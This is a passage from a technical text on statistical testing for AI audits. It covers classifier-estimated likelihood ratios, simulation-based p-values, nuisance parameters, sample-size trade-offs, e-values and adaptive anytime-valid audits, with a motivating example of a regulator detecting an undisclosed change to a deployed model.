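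The auditor can remove each request's unknown mean by subtracting one score from the other. If the variance is 1, half the sum of the squared differences follows a chi-squared distribution with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, whatever the means, so the auditor can take the threshold from that distribution.

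## How a classifier trained on simulations becomes a test

The tests in the previous section need a formula for the probability of the data, but auditors often have only a simulator. Suppose a regulator has certified a language model and suspects that the developer has since trained the deployed version to flatter its users. The regulator can run the certified model to simulate the null hypothesis, and can train a copy of it on flattering replies to simulate the alternative. By scoring each response for flattery, length and tone, the regulator can collect as many triples of scores as it likes from either model, but it has no formula for the probability of a triple. A classifier trained to tell the two models' triples apart can estimate the likelihood ratio without a formula.

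### From classifier to likelihood ratio

Take equal numbers of simulated responses from the two hypotheses and label each one with its origin. For every response $x$, the classifier outputs a number $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the alternative. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy. The penalty is $-\ln s(x)$ for a response that came from the alternative and $-\ln(1-s(x))$ for one that came from the null hypothesis, so a confident mistake costs a lot. With many samples, the average penalty approaches

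$$-\tfrac12\sum_x\left[\,p_1(x)\ln s(x) + p_0(x)\ln\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr)\right].$$

A sufficiently flexible classifier can set $s(x)$ separately for each $x$, so we can minimise the sum one term at a time. The derivative of a term with respect to $s(x)$ is zero when $p_1(x)/s(x) = p_0(x)/(1-s(x))$. Solving this gives

$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)+p_1(x)}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{s^*(x)}{1-s^*(x)}=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

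The output rises with the likelihood ratio, so rejecting for a high output is the same as rejecting for a high likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that is the most powerful test. In the three-answer example, a perfectly trained classifier would output about 0.46 for a compliance, 0.50 for a question and 0.75 for a refusal. The log odds of these outputs equal the log ratios we calculated earlier from the probabilities.

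Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, prove this result for a squared-error penalty and note that cross-entropy and some other penalties also give an output that either always rises or always falls as the ratio increases. A classifier that outputs only "yes" or "no" and minimises its number of mistakes is not enough, because it shows only whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 1.

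### From one response to a batch

If the $n$ responses are independent, the auditor can train the classifier on single responses and add up the log odds:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{s(x_i)}{1-s(x_i)}.$$

To test a single response, the classifier only has to rank the possible responses correctly, but the sizes of the log odds also matter when testing a batch. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.60 for a refusal instead of 0.75 and is otherwise right. It still ranks the three answers correctly, but fewer than three compliances now offset a refusal, when it should take about seven. With 50 responses, under the normal approximation, the power falls from 0.84 to 0.82. This loss is small, but a classifier of long texts could be wrong in many more ways.

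Cranmer and colleagues offer a correction that works if the output always rises or always falls as the likelihood ratio increases. They show that the ratio of the output's densities under the two hypotheses then equals the likelihood ratio of the original data, so the auditor can make a histogram of the outputs under each hypothesis and divide one by the other. This is much easier than estimating the density of the data, because the output is a single number. They also suggest checking the estimated ratio by using it to weight the simulated responses from one hypothesis, which should make them resemble responses from the other. If a second classifier can be trained to tell the two sets apart, the estimated ratio is wrong.

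The other option is to train on whole batches, where each training example is $n$ responses with one label. By the same derivation, the output then gives the likelihood ratio of the batch, even if the responses depend on one another. But the classifier has a harder function to learn, and each example requires $n$ simulated responses.

Training on whole batches also suits an auditor who wants the best average power over several alternatives. For each batch from the alternative, the simulator should pick one of the alternatives according to the weights and draw all $n$ responses from it, not pick a new alternative for every response. For example, suppose the two feared changes from the previous section, more refusals and more questions, have equal weights and each batch has 50 responses. Under the normal approximation, a classifier trained on single responses from the mixture gives a test with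 average power of about 0.66. Running the two separate best tests, each at the 2.5% level, gives about 0.73, and the ideal whole-batch classifier would do at least as well.

### A valid p-value from any fixed statistic

No real network matches the ideal output exactly. For a simple null hypothesis, the error affects only the power of the test, because the auditor can set the threshold by simulation.

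The procedure is to compute the network's statistic $T$ for the observed batch, simulate $N$ more batches under the null hypothesis and compute $T$ for each of them. If the system meets the specification, all $N+1$ batches come from the same distribution, so the observed one is equally likely to have any rank among them. Let $b$ be the number of simulated batches whose $T$ is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is

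$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

If no two values of $T$ are equal, the probability that $p$ is at most $k/(N+1)$ is exactly $k/(N+1)$, for every whole number $k$ from 1 to $N+1$. Ties can only make the test more conservative. With 19 simulated batches, an auditor can get a test of size 0.05 by rejecting only when the observed batch ranks highest. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces the idea to Barnard in 1963.

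Phipson and Smyth warn against the more obvious formula, $b/N$. It is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many simulations would give, but it produces too many false alarms. With 20 simulated batches and a level of 0.05, the true false alarm rate would be 2/21, or 0.095. The error shrinks as $N$ grows but matters a great deal when someone runs many tests. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 simulations each and finds about 30 p-values of exactly zero, even though no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove these. An auditor who tests hundreds of clauses of a policy would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

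The ranking argument does not depend on how $T$ was built. A network that has learned nothing still gives a valid test, though its power is no higher than its size. One that has learned to recognise only compliances gives the compliance-counting test from the previous section, which has about half the power of the best test. Cranmer and colleagues credit Neal (2007) with the physicists' version of this point, which is that a poor classifier reduces power but the inference stays valid if the distribution of the classifier's output is correct.

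The argument has two conditions. First, the auditor must fix the network before computing any p-values and use fresh simulations for the ranking. A network often gives unusually low scores to the null batches it trained on, so a new batch from a compliant system would look extreme beside them. Second, the simulator must reproduce the null hypothesis exactly, including the mix of prompts, the sampling temperature and the behaviour of the grader, because any error in the simulator carries over to the p-value.

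### When the null hypothesis has unknown parameters

A nuisance parameter breaks the second condition. The simulated batches come from the value the auditor assumed, while the observed batch comes from the true value, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. In the three-answer example, if the grader mistakes a fraction $\nu$ of clarifying questions for refusals and the auditor knows only that $\nu$ is between 0 and 0.2, the ten-refusal threshold is no longer safe because it assumes a perfect grader.

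The most cautious remedy is to choose a threshold that works for every value of the nuisance parameter. Here the worst case is $\nu=0.2$, which raises the threshold to 16 refusals. The table compares this test with a third, which counts only compliances and so doesn't depend on how the grader divides the other responses.

| Test on 100 responses | False-alarm probability, $\nu=0$ | False-alarm probability, $\nu=0.2$ | Power, $\nu=0$ | Power, $\nu=0.2$ |
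|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more refusals | 0.028 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 16 or more refusals | below 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 61 or fewer compliances | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The worst-case threshold keeps the size below 0.05 but loses more than half the power if the grader is perfect. Finding the worst case can also be hard. *MSTest* (2024) describes software for testing economic time-series models. The software searches for the nuisance values that give the highest simulated p-value. Because the region to search can be very large, it can restrict the search to values that are compatible with the data, an idea from Dufour (2006).

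Restricting the search in this way uses the data twice, so the auditor has to allow for the chance that the restricted region misses the true value. If that chance is 0.01, for example, a test at the 0.04 level within the region keeps the overall false-alarm probability at or below 0.05. *Testing in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2012) analyses a less careful scheme, a data-dependent threshold whose worst-case false-alarm probability exceeds the intended level at every sample size, and contrasts it with one by Loh that respects the level.

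The parametric bootstrap is a remedy that needs less computation. The auditor finds the nuisance value that best fits the observed data under the null hypothesis, simulates data sets from that value and re-estimates it on each one. In the earlier example of a grader that flagged four audited transcripts and no clean ones, the best-fitting mean under the null hypothesis is two flags in each set. Drawing both counts from Poisson distributions with that mean gives a p-value of 0.020. The worst case over all possible means is 0.021, while the normal approximation gave 0.009. The bootstrap works well here, but it has no general guarantee, because the fitted value is not the true one. *Conditional inference in parametric models* (2012) reports that when the data determined the nuisance parameter accurately, the bootstrap's results were close to those of a simulation test that avoids this substitution,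 and that otherwise the results differed.

### Training towards a pivotal statistic

Counting compliances worked in the table because the number of compliances is pivotal, so one threshold is enough for every $\nu$. We found this statistic by thinking about the grader, but that is rarely possible with text or images. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, train a network to find a pivotal statistic.

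They train two networks against each other. The first is the usual classifier. The second, the adversary, receives only the classifier's output and predicts the value of the nuisance parameter. If the adversary can do better than guess from the parameter's overall distribution, the output still depends on the parameter. Training therefore looks for a classifier that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}},$$

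where each $\mathcal{L}$ is that network's own penalty and $\lambda$ sets how much independence from the nuisance parameter is worth. The training alternates between several updates of the adversary, which improve its predictions, and one update of the classifier, which lowers the combined objective.

Louppe and colleagues prove that if a classifier can be both optimal and pivotal, the solution of this contest is both. Often no such classifier exists, because the nuisance parameter can affect the features that separate the hypotheses. In that case, $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two properties. They do not prove that the practical algorithm, with its limited number of adversary updates, reaches the solution.

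In their toy example, the classifier separates two clouds of points in a plane, and the height of one cloud, the nuisance parameter, is uncertain. After ordinary training, the distribution of the classifier's scores changed a lot with this height. After adversarial training, it barely changed, because the classifier relied mostly on the points' horizontal position. Like the compliance count, the classifier discarded information that the nuisance parameter could corrupt.

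Their physics example shows that giving up information can increase power. The task was to detect 100 particle jets of a rare kind among 1,000 ordinary ones, when other collisions might or might not have contaminated the data. The measure was an approximate median significance, which extends power to problems with systematic uncertainty. It peaked at 7 with ordinary training and at about 7.8 with $\lambda=10$. With $\lambda=500$ the peak was lower again, because the classifier had lost too much accuracy. These are averages over five runs of a deliberately extreme case, with either no contamination or about 50 extra collisions at once.

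The trained statistic is only approximately pivotal, so the auditor still has to check the size of the test at different nuisance values. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, describes an alternative in which the classifier takes the nuisance parameter as an extra input and is evaluated at the value under test. Louppe and colleagues consider this approach more powerful in principle, but they chose a pivotal statistic because a classifier with extra inputs takes substantial resources to build and needs a threshold for every parameter value.

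### Likelihood-free frequentist inference

*Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (Dalmasso, Masserano and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model to learn those thresholds. It extends the method in *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (Dalmasso, Izbicki and Lee, 2020) and uses three separate sets of simulations: one for the statistic, one for the thresholds and one to check the result.

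For the statistic, they train a classifier to tell responses simulated at many parameter values from responses drawn from a fixed reference distribution $g$. The classifier receives the parameter values as inputs along with the response. With equal numbers from the two sources, its ideal odds are

$$O(x;\theta,\nu)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta,\nu)}{g(x)},$$

where $\theta$ is the parameter of interest. The reference cancels whenever we divide the odds at one parameter value by the odds at another, so a single trained classifier supplies the likelihood ratio between any two. The first statistic, ACORE, maximises over the unknowns:

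$$\Lambda(\theta_0)=\ln\frac{\max_{\nu}\prod_i O(x_i;\theta_0,\nu)}{\max_{\theta,\nu}\prod_i O(x_i;\theta,\nu)}.$$

If the classifier is perfect, this is the logarithm of the profile likelihood ratio. Maximising over many parameters can be slow and inaccurate, so the 2021 paper adds a second statistic, BFF, which averages over them with weights $\pi$:

$$\tau(\theta_0)=\frac{\int\prod_i O(x_i;\theta_0,\nu)\,d\pi(\nu)}{\int\!\int\prod_i O(x_i;\theta,\nu)\,d\pi(\theta,\nu)}.$$

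Low values of either statistic are evidence against the null hypothesis. When there are no nuisance parameters, $1/\tau$ is the weighted likelihood ratio from the previous section. A well-trained BFF test therefore has nearly the best average power for the weights $\pi$. Heinrich's networks avoid the separate maximisation. Other researchers learn the densities themselves with normalizing flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one.

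To find the thresholds, Dalmasso and colleagues draw parameter values at random, simulate one data set at each and compute the statistic. They then fit a quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the statistic from the parameter values. For the 5% quantile, fitting penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction has 5% of the values below it. Nearby parameter values usually need similar thresholds, so each simulation also helps to estimate the thresholds at neighbouring values. If the null hypothesis covers several parameter values, the auditor uses the lowest of their thresholds, which is again the worst case.

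Under regularity conditions, the size of the test approaches $\alpha$ as the number of simulations used to set the threshold grows, however bad the classifier is. Ranking gives a stronger guarantee, which holds exactly for any $N$, but it would need new simulations at every parameter value.

The thresholds are estimates, so the auditor checks them with the third set of simulations. For each simulated data set, the auditor tests the parameter values that generated it and records whether the test wrongly rejects them. Another model then estimates how often this happens in each part of the parameter space. Dalmasso and colleagues report the results as coverage, the probability that a confidence set contains the true value, which equals one minus the false-alarm probability at that value. Average coverage can meet the target even when coverage is too low in some regions. In one particle-counting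 example from the 2020 paper, 90% confidence sets had an overall coverage of 91.8%, but coverage was below 90% wherever the signal was weak and the background strong.

### How the method performed

The 2020 paper compares learned tests with the exact likelihood ratio test on two problems with known likelihoods and ten observations each. In the first, the observations are Poisson counts with an unknown mean. In the second, they come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The table gives the power, averaged over parameter values, with each classifier trained on 1,000 simulations.

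| Classifier | Poisson counts | Normal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic discriminant | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Exact likelihood ratio | 0.54 | 0.92 |

All the classifiers passed the check for valid 90% confidence sets, even the one with a power of 0.12. The quadratic discriminant fits one normal distribution to each class. This suits the Poisson counts but cannot represent a mixture with two peaks, and extra simulations did not help. On each problem, the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy had the highest power. An auditor can measure cross-entropy on held-out simulations without knowing the true likelihood, so it is a practical way to choose between classifiers.

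The 2021 paper uses the normal mixture again but computes the likelihood ratio exactly, to test only the thresholds. Quantile regression reached the intended 90% coverage with 1,000 simulations in total, while the standard approach used 1,000 at every point of a grid. The chi-squared threshold from Wilks's theorem gave too little coverage with 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The failure with 1,000 observations is puzzling because the mixture seems to meet the theorem's conditions when its two centres are far apart, so the result for 10 observations is more convincing.

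In a third experiment, with data too complex for any formula, Dalmasso and colleagues estimated the energy of muons, a kind of subatomic particle, from simulated detector images with 51,200 cells. They used 738,930 images to train the classifier, 123,155 to learn the thresholds and 24,631 to check coverage. Coverage matched the intended 68.3% whether the classifier received the total energy, 28 summary features or the whole image, but the intervals were noticeably shorter with the whole image. Training took about 15 minutes of processor time. A standard Bayesian simulation method needed about an hour for each muon, could not handle the full images and gave wider intervals.

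The muon problem had no nuisance parameters. When a problem has them, searching for the worst-case threshold can become impractical, so Dalmasso and colleagues use approximations. For ACORE they simulate at the best-fitting nuisance values, as in the parametric bootstrap, and for BFF they average over the nuisance parameters. They tried both on a version of the on-off problem with 70 expected background events and 15 expected signal events, aiming for 90% coverage. ACORE's coverage was about 96% throughout, so it lost power. BFF produced shorter intervals, but its coverage fell below 90% where the signal was strong and the background weak. ACORE with chi-squared thresholds had nearly 100% coverage.

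Neither approximation achieved the intended coverage everywhere, even though this problem had only one nuisance parameter. The check showed where BFF failed, so an auditor could decline to rely on it there or run more simulations to set the thresholds. Coverage is harder to achieve with many nuisance parameters. *Conformal Calibration of Statistical Confidence Sets* (2024) notes that current methods often work poorly in that case, because guaranteeing coverage typically requires a computationally intensive numerical search in many dimensions.

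## How many simulated and observed responses a test needs

A classifier approaches the likelihood ratio as its training set grows, but an auditor can simulate only a finite number of responses. Observed responses are limited too, because a provider may restrict access to the deployed system. An auditor who has too few of one kind can partly compensate with more of the other. Below, $n$ is the number of observed responses and $N$ is the number of simulated responses from each hypothesis.

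### Trading simulations for observations

Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, study an auditor with two simulators, one for each hypothesis. The auditor must decide which of the two distributions produced all $n$ observed responses. The auditor knows only that both distributions belong to some broad class and that the total variation distance between them is at least $\epsilon$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the three-answer example it is 0.10, the rise in the probability of a refusal.

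Gerber and Polyanskiy ask how large $n$ and $N$ must be for some test to work on every pair of distributions in the class, including the hardest. (They use the letters differently: their $m$ is $n$ here and their $n$ is $N$.) One of their classes contains distributions over $k$ kinds of response in which no kind is more than a constant number of times as common as the average. For this class, up to constant factors, the auditor needs

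$$n \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad N \ge \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad nN \ge \frac{k}{\epsilon^4}.$$

The condition on $n$ alone would apply even if the auditor knew both distributions exactly, and the condition on $N$ alone applies even with unlimited observations. When both conditions hold, only the product $nN$ matters, so an auditor with ten times as many observations needs only a tenth as many simulations.

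The table assumes 10,000 kinds of response and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, and sets the unknown constants to 1. Its last column gives the chance of a correct decision from a test that only counts matches, in a simple case described below.

| Observed responses, $n$ | Simulated responses per hypothesis, $N$ | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.90 |
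| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.92 |

Roughly a million simulations are enough to estimate both distributions to within $\epsilon$. Gerber and Polyanskiy prove that an auditor who uses the fewest possible observations needs at least that many simulations. They admit that this looks pessimistic, since the appeal of simulation-based testing was to avoid learning the whole distribution.

With 10,000 observed responses, the auditor can run the test without accurately estimating the probability of each kind of response. Ten thousand simulations spread over 10,000 kinds leave more than a third of the kinds unseen, so the individual estimates are nearly useless. But the auditor can still count matches, which are pairs of one observed and one simulated response of the same kind. If the observed responses come from the null hypothesis, they should match simulations from the null slightly more often than simulations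 from the alternative.

In the simple case, half the kinds have probability $(1+\epsilon)/k$ under the null hypothesis and $(1-\epsilon)/k$ under the alternative, and the other half have these probabilities reversed. Two responses from the same distribution match with probability $(1+\epsilon^2)/k$, and two from different distributions match with probability $(1-\epsilon^2)/k$. There are $nN$ pairs for each simulator, so the expected difference between the two counts of matches is $2nN\epsilon^2/k$. Each count is about $nN/k$, so when simulations are scarce the difference varies by chance by about $\sqrt{2nN/k}$. Dividing one by the other gives

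$$\frac{2nN\epsilon^2/k}{\sqrt{2nN/k}} = \epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{2nN}{k}},$$

which is large enough to notice once $nN$ reaches about $k/\epsilon^4$. With 10,000 of each kind of response, the auditor should expect about 10,100 matches with the right simulator and 9,900 with the wrong one, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 140.

Gerber and Polyanskiy's test compares the squared distances between the observed frequencies and each set of simulated frequencies. With so few observations, the observed frequencies are very noisy, so neither distance is a reliable estimate on its own. But both distances contain the same noisy term, which cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The result is the difference in match rates, with a correction in case one simulator's responses repeat more often than the other's.

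Simulating a response from a certified language model costs about as much as observing one from the deployed model, whereas in particle physics a simulation is usually much cheaper than an experiment. When the two cost the same, the last row of the table is by far the cheapest, with 30,000 responses in total compared with about two million for the first row. But an auditor can't choose it if the provider allows only a few hundred requests.

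These are worst-case rates, and they depend heavily on how much detail the auditor keeps. For continuous scores with a density that doesn't change too steeply, the minimum $N$ grows as $\epsilon^{-(2+d/2)}$, where $d$ is the number of scores per response. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is about 3,000 simulations for three scores and ten million for ten. A network can succeed with far fewer simulations if the real difference between the hypotheses is simple, but this can't be proved in advance. Reducing each response to a few relevant scores before training therefore seems wise.

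Gerber and Polyanskiy report later work on a test that uses a trained classifier instead of counting matches. The classifier sorts the observed responses into two groups, and the test uses only the number in each. This test also comes close to the best possible rates, provided that training keeps both the classifier's error rate and the variance of its output low. When simulations are scarce, the most accurate classifier does not necessarily give the most powerful test.

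### The trade-off in real data

Exact matches are rare in text and images. In *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023) replace match counts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. Their statistic is the observed data's average similarity to simulations from the alternative, minus its average similarity to simulations from the null. If the kernel equals 1 for identical points and 0 otherwise, the test goes back to counting exact matches.

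They also allow for observed data in which only a fraction $\delta$ comes from the alternative. This seems closer to most audits, since an update may spoil a system's behaviour on only a few requests. Their guarantee then requires $n$ to grow as $1/\delta^2$, so a change that affects a tenth of the responses takes about a hundred times as many observations to detect as one that affects them all.

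Gerber and colleagues looked for the trade-off in experiments, because a worst-case theorem does not show that it occurs with ordinary data. They began with the simple case above, using 100 kinds and $\epsilon = 0.3$, and estimated error rates from 10,000 runs. The combinations of $n$ and $N$ that gave equal error appeared to follow the predicted curve.

They then trained neural networks to supply the kernel for two harder problems. In the image problem, the null data were photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. In the alternative, a third of the images came from a generative model. The other problem used simulated collisions with and without a Higgs boson. In both problems, more observations reduced the number of simulations needed for a given error rate, though observations and simulations were not interchangeable. The simulation counts included those used for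 training.

The theorem covers only a kernel chosen in advance, so it doesn't explain the results for trained kernels. The image result is better supported than the Higgs result, because the Higgs error rates come from a normal approximation instead of repeated trials. On the image problem, the trained kernels had more power than tests based on an ordinary classifier when both were trained on 1,920 examples. On the Higgs problem, a kernel test and a classifier that counted events above a threshold performed about equally well.

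Gerber and colleagues saved simulations by using the same ones to train the kernel and compute the statistic, which worked better than splitting them between the two tasks. The simulations used to set the threshold still had to be separate.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

So far we have assumed that the auditor fixes $n$ before starting. In practice auditors watch the results come in, stop early if the evidence looks strong and collect more if it is borderline. Each extra look increases the overall probability of a rejection by chance.

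In the three-answer example, the refusal-counting tests for 50 and 100 responses have sizes of 0.038 and 0.028. An auditor who tests after 50 responses and again after 100, and rejects if either test does, has a false-alarm probability of 0.053. For a two-sided 5% test on a normally distributed statistic, the false-alarm probability rises to about 0.14 after five equally spaced looks and 0.19 after ten. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

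The auditor can plan the looks in advance and make each threshold stricter, or use a measure of evidence that remains valid however often they look.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a nonnegative number $E$ whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

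The likelihood ratio of a single response is an e-value. In the three-answer example, it is 0.857 for a compliance, 1 for a question and 3 for a refusal. For a system that meets the specification, its expected value is

$$0.70 \times 0.857 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.$$

The auditor can reinvest the winnings by multiplying the e-values together as the responses arrive. Starting from $W_0 = 1$, the running product after $t$ responses is $W_t = E_1 E_2 \cdots E_t$. Each new e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then states that if the null hypothesis is true,

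$$P\left(W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

An auditor who stops betting as soon as the product reaches $1/\alpha$ has an expected final wealth of at most 1, because no stopping rule can make bets without an expected profit profitable on average. If the auditor reached $1/\alpha$ with a probability greater than $\alpha$, the expected wealth would exceed 1. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the auditor can therefore check the product after every response, stop at any point and reject whenever it reaches 20, and the size will not exceed 0.05. The batch with 30 compliances, 13 questions and 7 refusals was about 21 times as probable after the feared change, so it would be just enough to reject.

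How soon the product reaches 20 depends on how fast its logarithm grows when the alternative is true. For the likelihood ratio, the average growth per response is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the alternative from the null hypothesis:

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.70} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.25} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.05} \approx 0.0723.$$

No other e-value grows faster on average. Dividing $\ln 20$ (about 3.00) by 0.0723 gives an average of about 41 responses before rejection. The true average is somewhat higher because the refusal that ends the test usually pushes the product past 20. The product can exceed 20 by at most a factor of three, which adds at most 15 responses to the average.

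A test that lets the auditor stop at any time has less power than the best fixed-sample test if the auditor looks only once, at the end. With one look after 50 responses, requiring the product to be at least 20 gives a power of about 0.58 under the normal approximation, while the best fixed-sample test has 0.84. An auditor who knows there will be exactly 50 responses and one look should use the fixed-sample test.

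### An e-value from simulations

An auditor with only a simulator can't compute the likelihood ratio, but can still construct an e-value. Forré and Brenner (2026), in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing*, do it with one observed response $x$ and $K$ fresh simulations $z_1,\dots,z_K$ from the null hypothesis. Let $h$ be any positive function, such as the exponential of a trained network's output. Their e-value is

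$$E = \frac{(K+1)\,h(x)}{h(x)+h(z_1)+\cdots+h(z_K)}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the observed response and the $K$ simulated ones are independent draws from the same distribution. They are therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them changes no probabilities, so each of the $K+1$ responses has the same expected share of the total in the denominator. The shares sum to 1, so each has an expected value of $1/(K+1)$, and multiplying this by $K+1$ gives exactly 1.

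The proof only requires the auditor to fix $h$ before seeing $x$, so a badly trained network causes no extra false alarms. This is also true of the ranking method, but here the auditor doesn't have to fix the number of responses in advance.

The denominator includes $h(x)$ because the more obvious formula, which divides $h(x)$ by the average of $h$ over the simulations alone, does not give an e-value. In the three-answer example with $K=1$ and the exact likelihood ratio as $h$, that formula's expected value under the null hypothesis is 1.083. Over 50 responses this compounds to about 55, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

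Including $h(x)$ also limits the e-value to at most $K+1$, whatever the response. With $K=1$, for example, a refusal can at most double the running product instead of tripling it, so rejection at the 0.05 level takes at least five responses. With $K=10$, if the simulations are seven compliances and three questions, a refusal has an e-value of 2.75, close to its likelihood ratio of 3.

Forré and Brenner prove a limit on how much evidence the method loses. Relative to the KL divergence, the average growth per response falls by at most

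$$\ln\left(1+\frac{\chi^2}{K+1}\right)+\frac{a^2}{2}+b.$$

The logarithmic term is the penalty for using only $K$ simulations. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the sum over all responses of $(p_1-p_0)^2/p_0$, which is about 0.214 in the three-answer example. The approximation gap $a$ is the largest error in the log likelihood ratio for the best network of the chosen design, ignoring any constant offset. The optimisation gap $b$ is the growth lost because training stopped short of the best network.

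With ideal training, $a$ and $b$ are zero. The table gives the average number of responses before rejection at the 0.05 level, ignoring overshoot. The exact figures come from summing over the possible simulated responses.

| Simulations per response, $K$ | Average guaranteed by the bound | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guarantee | 101 |
| 10 | 57 | 48 |
| 100 | 43 | 42 |
| Likelihood ratio known | 41 | 41 |

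Ten simulations per response are nearly enough here. Going from 10 to 100 reduces the number of observed responses needed by about six, but raises the number of simulations used during the test from about 480 to 4,200. This is worthwhile only if collecting an observed response takes far more resources than running a simulation.

The approximation gap matters more when the departure is small. With $K=100$ and log ratios accurate to within 0.1, the guaranteed average rises from 43 to 46. If the error can reach 0.38, the guarantee disappears, because $a^2/2$ is then as large as the remaining growth. The network might still do well, since the bound assumes that errors are as harmful as possible. The bound also assumes unlimited training data, so it can't be used to estimate how many simulations training requires.

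A single e-value near zero can wipe out the evidence from many earlier responses. Forré and Brenner suggest staking only part of the accumulated wealth on each response. If the auditor stakes half, no response can reduce the wealth by more than half, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

They also describe a version for an auditor with no particular alternative in mind. After each response, the auditor retrains the network on all the responses observed so far and on simulations from the null hypothesis, then applies it to the next response. The test remains valid because the auditor trains the network on a response only after applying the network to it. The test will probably be slow at first because the network has few observed responses to learn from.

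The null hypothesis must still be a single distribution that the simulator reproduces exactly, and the observed responses must be independent. Forré and Brenner leave composite hypotheses and dependent data to future work. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a grader with an unknown error rate or a conversation in which each response depends on the previous ones. The paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence on the performance of trained networks.

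### Audits that choose their next question

Many auditors adapt both which questions they ask and how many. If a system makes mistakes on chemistry questions, they ask more about chemistry. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the results no longer represent the system's average performance. Zhou and colleagues therefore define hypotheses that such an audit can test.

Here, a group of inputs is a failure mode if it makes up at least a stated share of all inputs (5% in the experiments) and the system's average score on it is below a target $q$. At each step, the auditor picks a group of at least that size, draws an input from it at random and scores the response. The choice of group can depend on all earlier results.

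The audit tests two null hypotheses at once. One, the "model's null", is that the system has no failure modes. The auditor bets against it by betting that the system will do worse than $q$ on the chosen group. If $q$ is 0.83 and the auditor bets on a success rate of 0.73, a wrong answer multiplies the running product by $0.27/0.17$, or about 1.59, and a right answer multiplies it by $0.73/0.83$, or about 0.88. If the system's true success rate on every group is at least 0.83, these bets make no profit on average, whichever groups the auditor picks. Seven wrong answers in a row would take the product past 20, and the auditor would then conclude that a failure mode exists, without having to identify it.

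The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of cases and stay on failure modes from then on. The bet against this null is that the system will do better than $q$ on the groups the auditor chooses. If the product for this bet reaches 20, the system passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no anytime-valid test of this null can have more power than its false-alarm limit, so the betting starts only once the budget has run out. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor can run both tests at the 0.05 level without correction. If neither product reaches 20, the audit is inconclusive.

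A pass means only that this strategy did not settle on a failure mode. To conclude that no failure mode exists, the auditor needs a strategy that is certain to find one eventually if one exists, and even then the conclusion holds only in the limit of a large budget. The guarantee also depends on drawing inputs at random from a large enough group. A red-teamer who finds a fault by writing a single devious prompt has not sampled from 5% of the system's inputs.

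Zhou and colleagues planted failures of different sizes in simulated results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and ran each audit 100 times. Strategies fixed in advance often missed the planted failure and passed the system. Adaptive strategies found failures much more often, and one given the failure's location needed only 15 to 25 observations. When there was no failure, the audits usually passed the system, but the adaptive ones took considerably longer.

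The most powerful method in these tests adjusted its predicted failure rate as results came in. It also divided its initial stake among many possible starting times, so that it didn't lose it all while the auditor was still searching. The same method did best on a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the category labels.

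### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Stopping a test early can also save time and money. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, explains that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while developers release models faster. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps running test items whose results are still uncertain and stops when the estimates are precise or stable enough. The tool uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, described in Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, so the results on each item inform the estimates for the others.

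The conference abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in an evaluation of 200 items with ten runs each.

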